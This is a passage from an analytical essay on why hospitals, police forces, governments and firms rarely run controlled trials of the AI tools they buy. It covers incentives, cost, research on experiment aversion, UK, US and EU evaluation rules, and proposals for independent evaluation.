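The model can also explain why Google and Microsoft did test their products. They may have expected good results, or had sceptical customers to persuade. But because the model can explain both why companies run trials and why they don't, it is hard to refute without knowing what the companies believed beforehand. If the model is right, vendors will tend to test their better products, and untested tools may not work as well.

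Once colleagues regard a purchase as a success, a good evaluation result adds little to the reputation of the manager who championed it, while a null result could damage that reputation. A Boston Review commentary on aid describes how agencies reward staff for starting programmes and spending money, not for learning. Evaluation budgets then tend to go on delivery, and nobody wants to delay a launch to collect baseline data.

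The British government's AI pilots show some signs of this. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a post by the Government Digital Service, lists difficulty in showing value early on among the barriers that teams often met. The successes it reports include counts of use, such as 150,000 probation meetings summarised by AI and millions of scans supported. The government is now moving to fewer, larger projects, which may help overcome shared obstacles but also makes a null result more politically damaging.

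For police leaders, the public's support matters most. The Metropolitan Police published figures showing arrests and a fall in crime, and announced more cameras a month later. A comparison with similar areas might have strengthened its case, but the force did not need one to expand. The model fits this sequence, but so does the simpler explanation that the force thought the arrests justified the cameras whatever happened to crime.

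Corduneanu-Huci, Dorsch and Maarek studied randomised trials in developing countries and found that politics influenced when and where the trials took place and which partners took part. Political polarisation made the effect stronger. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI tools.

### One buyer pays and every buyer learns

A hospital might want to know what difference its alert makes and still not pay for a trial. Suppose a trial costs £2 million and the result would be worth £20,000 to each of the 500 hospitals that use the alert. The result would be worth £10 million in total, five times the cost of the trial. But a hospital that paid for the trial alone would spend £2 million to gain £20,000, and the other 499 would learn the result for free. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and the Boston Review commentary treats this as a reason for underinvestment separate from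 any fear of bad news.

Results don't transfer perfectly between hospitals, which weakens the argument somewhat. If an alert's effect depends on local staffing, a hospital gains less from another hospital's trial and more from running its own. But the total value of any single trial is then also lower.

If the 500 hospitals shared the cost equally, each would pay £4,000, but somebody would have to organise that, and each hospital would do best if the others paid. A vendor that sells to all of them could recover the cost, so the College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that forces ask suppliers to fund an independent evaluation. A force can argue that good results would make the product more appealing to other forces. By Pritchett's reasoning, though, the suppliers most likely to agree are those already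 confident of the result, and a supplier that pays may want a say in the design or in what gets published. Public and charitable funders don't have this conflict of interest, and they paid for the Swedish trial and much of the one in Tennessee. The College also lists public funding sources, including the Home Office.

### Whether people object to experiments

Leaders may also avoid trials because they expect the public to dislike being experimented on. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often approved of giving everyone policy A, or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better (quoted in Bownds, 2019, *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*).

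Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that most of the apparent aversion to experiments was a statistical illusion. Suppose an experiment gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30% of people can't eat dairy while a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. A fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of whichever tested policy they like less.

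In the original studies, different people had rated each policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to simulate pairs of ratings from the same person. They used new data to estimate how closely such ratings correlate. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked policy, so the aversion had disappeared. They left out two other scenarios because they thought the wording was unfair. In one, a hospital director could remind doctors about preventing deadly infections with either posters or badges. Only people who read about the experiment learned that the director knew of both methods and was giving each group of doctors just one.

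The original team then ran five preregistered studies in which the same people rated the policies and the experiments. Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer reported that people did object to some experiments even while approving of both policies (abstract in the blog post *Is randomization repugnant?*, 2020). Another group later repeated one of the original studies and tried six variations (described in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). The aversion appeared again in the exact repeat, but the group concluded from the variations that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli object in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the variations changed many things at once, and that some of their measures did show aversion.

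People probably do object to some experiments, depending on what the experiment involves and how it is described. Such objections are unlikely to explain much of why organisations don't run comparisons of AI tools. Most trials of these tools compare them with usual practice, so they don't reveal a hidden alternative, and in Sweden almost nobody opted out. People are more likely to object when they see the tool as a benefit and random assignment leaves them without it. In Norway, when researchers assigned children to small-group maths lessons at random, parents worried that those left out would lose motivation.

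Leaders' expectations could matter even if the public doesn't mind trials. The Aarhus article quotes the original team's warning that policymakers who expect objections may skip trials or run them in secret. A police chief who has never proposed choosing camera sites by lottery doesn't know whether residents would object.

### Missing records, attribution and cost

The lack of a baseline did the most harm in software development, because few companies had recorded how long tasks took without AI, and developers are now reluctant to work without it. The civil service was the next worst affected, although the random allocation of licences at the Department for Business and Trade could have made up for the lack of a baseline there. Safeguards for people in distress were also among the worst affected, because a chatbot company seldom learns what happened to a user before or after a conversation.

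In other cases the records existed, and the main obstacle was working out whether the AI had caused any change in outcomes. This was hardest in Croydon, because there was one pilot site, crime was falling across London and extra officers were on the street. It was next hardest for sepsis alerts, because an alert can change the diagnoses and treatments that an analyst later uses to judge it. The problem was smaller in Denmark and easier to avoid, because the region could have introduced the software at different times in different places.

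Sample size was the main problem for crime forecasts and for safeguards against rare disasters. Schools and the Swedish screening programme had the fewest obstacles, since both had good records and a natural way to form groups to compare. Most schools still don't make the comparison, so practical difficulty can't be the only reason.

Organisations also cite cost and a lack of analysts. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports possible reasons why hospitals skip even local accuracy checks, including cost, too little technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires the checks. The University of Minnesota researchers who suggested these reasons found that checks were more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those that had built their own models.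 The finding about hospitals that built their own models fits the lack-of-analysts explanation well, because a hospital that can build a model has people who can test one.

In Norway, too, government agencies with their own analysts reported running more trials. Gopinathan, Elgersma and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, surveyed agencies about their trials of public policies, not specifically of AI. The public health institute, the welfare administration and the tax administration mostly ran evaluations with their own staff, and each reported more than 15 randomised trials in five years. Three agencies that commissioned evaluations from others reported between one and five each. Having analysts may lead to more trials, though agencies that already want to run trials will also hire analysts to do so.

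The agencies also described legal obstacles. Norwegian officials have usually read the country's health research law as requiring every participant's consent, which can make it impossible to randomise whole areas. Welfare law entitles everyone who qualifies to the same benefits, so a comparison group can't receive less than the law provides. An AI tool that adds to existing services fits within this rule more easily than a cut in benefits would. Politicians' impatience was another problem. In 2018 the Norwegian government set a new limit on pupils per teacher without waiting for a trial of extra teachers to finish. The limit changed conditions in the comparison schools, so the researchers had to restrict their conclusions to the first two grades.

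Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing AI tools than for not testing many other programmes. An essay in SSIR, a magazine for non-profits and their funders, points out that trials are expensive because of data collection, especially household surveys, and that random assignment costs almost nothing. Hospitals, police forces and schools already record deaths, crimes and test scores, and access to software is easy to control. Analysts' time, ethics reviews and data-sharing agreements still cost money, and the data are no help if nobody can link them to the people who had the tool.

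Tools that change during a trial are a more serious difficulty, because the result may describe an outdated version. An organisation can partly avoid this by comparing people who have a subscription to the tool, including all its updates, with people who don't. This would show what difference the subscription made over the period, but not which version was responsible. A large improvement near the end could still make the result out of date. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends quick evaluations during the initial roll-out and regular ones afterwards, with plans that allow for changes in the tool.

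### What the rules require

Most official rules on AI require organisations to test, monitor or audit their tools. An organisation can do all three without learning whether a tool makes any difference. A rule requiring organisations to show a benefit would have to specify what they should compare the tool with.

Two sets of British guidance recommend such a comparison, but neither is binding. The UK guidance on AI evaluation asks evaluators to consider experimental methods first and rule out any that are unsuitable. It also recommends that many AI projects receive more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and carry unusual risks. The College of Policing's advice, published four months before the Croydon pilot began, calls a randomised trial the most robust method and offers difference-in-differences as a fallback. But it recommends doing this evaluation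 after a force has decided to roll a tool out further, by which time there may be fewer places without the tool to compare with.

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, wrote its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The office warns that a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time, and that the promised financial savings have not yet appeared. Yet none of the guide's 38 suggested questions is about a comparison group. One is whether it is clear how a pilot will measure success, and another is whether evidence will guide decisions to stop or expand. A department could answer yes to both while relying on a survey showing that users are satisfied.

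American federal agencies have firmer duties. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For AI with a high impact on people, agencies must test the system in realistic conditions before using it, write an assessment of its expected benefits and risks, and monitor it afterwards. Contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. The paper considers these memos and their 2024 predecessors the most concrete requirements of this kind in federal law. But none of the requirements it describes calls for a comparison group, and a later administration could withdraw the memos without Congress.

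An older law, the Evidence Act of 2018, comes closer. It requires agencies to plan evaluations of their significant programmes, and official guidance on it treats randomised trials and quasi-experiments as the best way to measure effects. But agencies decide which programmes are significant. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights in 2024, including facial recognition, but Ho and colleagues found no mention of AI in its evaluation plan for 2025. The plans of seven other departments and agencies also did not mention evaluating AI.

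Agencies can also meet a duty to report performance by choosing easy measures. Homeland Security uses software to pick out travellers and cargo for checks. A report on this system showed that the department had beaten its target on every measure, including how often the system was running, how many shipments officers examined and the value of the drugs they seized. None of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms. Ho and colleagues describe how a 1993 law on government performance led some agencies to set goals they knew they could meet. Pritchett's model would predict this when budgets depend on the results.

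The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts duties on companies as well as public bodies. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and monitor their systems after selling them. Deployers must monitor the systems in use, and many public bodies must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require either group to show that people are better off with the system than without it.

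The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six AI companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can confirm that a company runs its safeguards as promised without finding out whether those safeguards prevent any harm.

### Proposals for independent evaluation

Ho and colleagues want governments to use the laws they already have. Agencies would report performance for every AI project, monitor quality more closely where the stakes are higher, and run randomised trials only for the most important systems. High-impact AI would count as significant under the Evidence Act unless an agency could show otherwise, whereas at present an agency can leave AI out of its plans without giving a reason.

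A trial in Colorado has been offered as a model. The state's labour department, the federal labour department and a Stanford University laboratory tested generative AI that helped staff establish the facts in claims for benefits. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than in the past, but it saved no time compared with the control group. A before-and-after study would have made it look like a success. The tool may have made decisions more consistent between reviewers, which could be valuable even if the work was no faster.

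Ho and colleagues also compare methods by whether they can show cause and effect. They say that accuracy benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits can't, but that pilots and randomised trials can. However, many pilots, like the cross-government Copilot trial, have no comparison group, so they can't show cause and effect either.

Contracts can prevent testing altogether. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed an AI product licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests the vendor may not have cared much about it. Ho and colleagues want Congress and the budget office to make such clauses unenforceable when the government buys AI that affects people's rights or safety. This would remove a barrier to testing, but buyers who are allowed to test a tool may still have no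 reason to do so.

The proposals on funding and independence do more to address incentives. Ho and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit modelled on MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies helped to set up in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. A special fund could pay for trials that agencies can't afford from their own budgets. This would ease the public-good problem, and the evaluators would not depend on a tool's success, though they would still need deployers to give them access.

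Evaluation staff are also scarce. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time evaluators. Ho and colleagues recommend lending academics to agencies. A small federal evaluation office did this and completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards, but it no longer exists under the second Trump administration.

One objection to more evaluation is that it would slow the adoption of useful tools. Ho and colleagues reply that clear evidence could speed up the spread of tools that work. They may be right, but they don't estimate either effect. A staggered roll-out in random order would reduce the conflict between evaluation and fast adoption.

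### When a comparison is not worth making

Some tools don't deserve a trial. An evaluation helps an organisation save money only if the result might change what it does:

value of a trial = chance that it changes the decision × gain from the better decision − cost of the trial

Suppose a writing assistant costs £200 a year for each person, and there is a 25% chance that a £60,000 trial would show it to be useless and lead the buyer to cancel. A firm with 200 staff spends £40,000 a year on licences, so the expected saving over three years is 25% of £120,000, or £30,000, which is half the cost of the trial. For an organisation with 50,000 staff, the expected saving is £7.5 million. Small buyers are therefore right to rely on other people's evidence, but the cost of a trial doesn't justify tax authorities and health services doing the same.

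A tool that is cheap and easy to cancel also does less damage if it turns out to be useless. The National Audit Office, writing about innovation, calls it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the value-for-money tests used for established technology. An early pilot may reasonably aim only to find out whether a tool works at all and whether anyone wants it. But that argument no longer holds once an organisation buys the tool for thousands of people. Users can also find it hard to give up a tool that is easy to cancel, as METR found with developers.

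The SSIR essay gives several reasons to delay a trial. If staff have not yet learned to deliver a programme, a trial will probably find no effect, and the programme's supporters will dismiss the result as out of date. A trial that is too small may be inconclusive, which the essay considers worse than doing nothing because the money could have helped people. These are good reasons to postpone or pool trials, but an organisation that would rather not know the result can also use them as an excuse, since someone can always say that a tool is not ready. Setting a date or a number of users that will trigger the evaluation would make that excuse harder to use.

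Pritchett himself later criticised the enthusiasm for trials. According to Oxfam, he still supported a focus on results but saw the emphasis on randomised trials as a thin form of accountability. In *Lant Pritchett’s fondest 10th birthday wishes to the Poverty Action Lab*, Blattman quotes Pritchett's complaint that the success of the trials movement in development was "entirely faith-based". Its supporters had promised that trials would lead to better policies, and he thought they were taking this on trust.

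Pritchett (2023), in *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice*, gives a more technical argument, which starts with trousers. American men's heights have a standard deviation of about three inches. If men overstate their height by an inch or two, trousers cut to the height each man reports will fit better than trousers cut to the accurately measured average. A biased local figure can therefore beat an unbiased average from elsewhere. Roughly,

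typical error from using the average = how much the true effect varies between places

typical error from using local data = how biased the local comparison is

Pritchett tested this on the wages of people from 42 countries who had moved to the United States. Simple comparisons, adjusted for differences such as age and education, suggested that migrants earned on average 5.71 times as much as similar people at home. A further correction for selection bias reduced the average to 4.87, so the simple figures were too high by an average of 0.84. But the corrected figures had a standard deviation of 3.3 across countries. A country that used its own biased figure would usually have been much closer to the truth than one that used the international average.

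This test favours local data. Pritchett had no randomised trials for the 42 countries, so he calculated the "true" effects by correcting the same local figures he was testing, which meant those figures were likely to be fairly close to the "true" effects. In an earlier study of small loans in six countries, where randomised trials were available, local figures did better only some of the time.

The argument still matters for AI tools because their effects seem to vary a lot from place to place. A hospital where staff ignore most sepsis alerts might learn more from its own before-and-after figures than from a trial elsewhere, provided the bias in those figures is smaller than the variation between hospitals. The bias is often larger, since a new definition of sepsis can change the recorded death rate by itself.

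Pritchett also considers correcting local figures for the average bias found in rigorous studies. An employer could ask staff how much time they save and subtract the amount by which people typically overestimate. This would cost much less than a trial in every office, but it would still require enough trials to show that the overestimate is roughly the same across workplaces. In Pritchett's own data, the bias varied between countries.

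### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations predict that an organisation will buy a tool and not test it. The UK guidance attributes the lack of evaluations to the technology's novelty. If that were the main reason, the share of good studies should rise quickly as AI becomes familiar. In Stanford's collection of papers on AI in education, the share with strong causal evidence rose only from about 2.5% to 3.1% between March and November 2026. This is some evidence against the novelty explanation, although eight months is a short time and most of these papers come from researchers, not from schools deciding what to buy.

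Cost and incentives are harder to separate. A funder could test which matters more by offering a free evaluation, with the result published whatever it showed, to a random half of the hospitals or police forces about to buy a tool. Most would accept if the obstacle were a lack of money and analysts, but many would refuse or ask to control publication if they feared a null result. The Department for Business and Trade had analysts, a budget and randomly assigned licences, and still chose a design without a comparison group, which lack of money can't easily explain. Nothing in its report suggests fear either, since it published unflattering results about Copilot. Perhaps nobody had asked for a comparison.

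Pritchett's model implies that managers who inherited a tool should be more willing to test it than those who bought it, because they have less to lose from a null result. Researchers could check this in organisations where the person in charge changed for a reason unrelated to the tool, such as retirement. They could also ask buyers to privately forecast the size of the tool's effect before a purchase. If the model is right, those with the lowest forecasts should be the least willing to run a trial. If cost is the main obstacle, willingness should depend much more on the organisation's size and budget.

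A legal duty to show benefits against a comparison group would provide another test if governments introduced it in stages, with half of the agencies starting a year before the rest. If agencies had not known that anyone expected these comparisons, the number of sound evaluations should jump among the agencies that started first. If they had feared the results, they would be more likely to evaluate only the tools they expected to do well, or to choose a weak comparison. The total number of evaluations could rise in either case, so somebody independent would have to judge which tools the agencies chose and how well they tested them.
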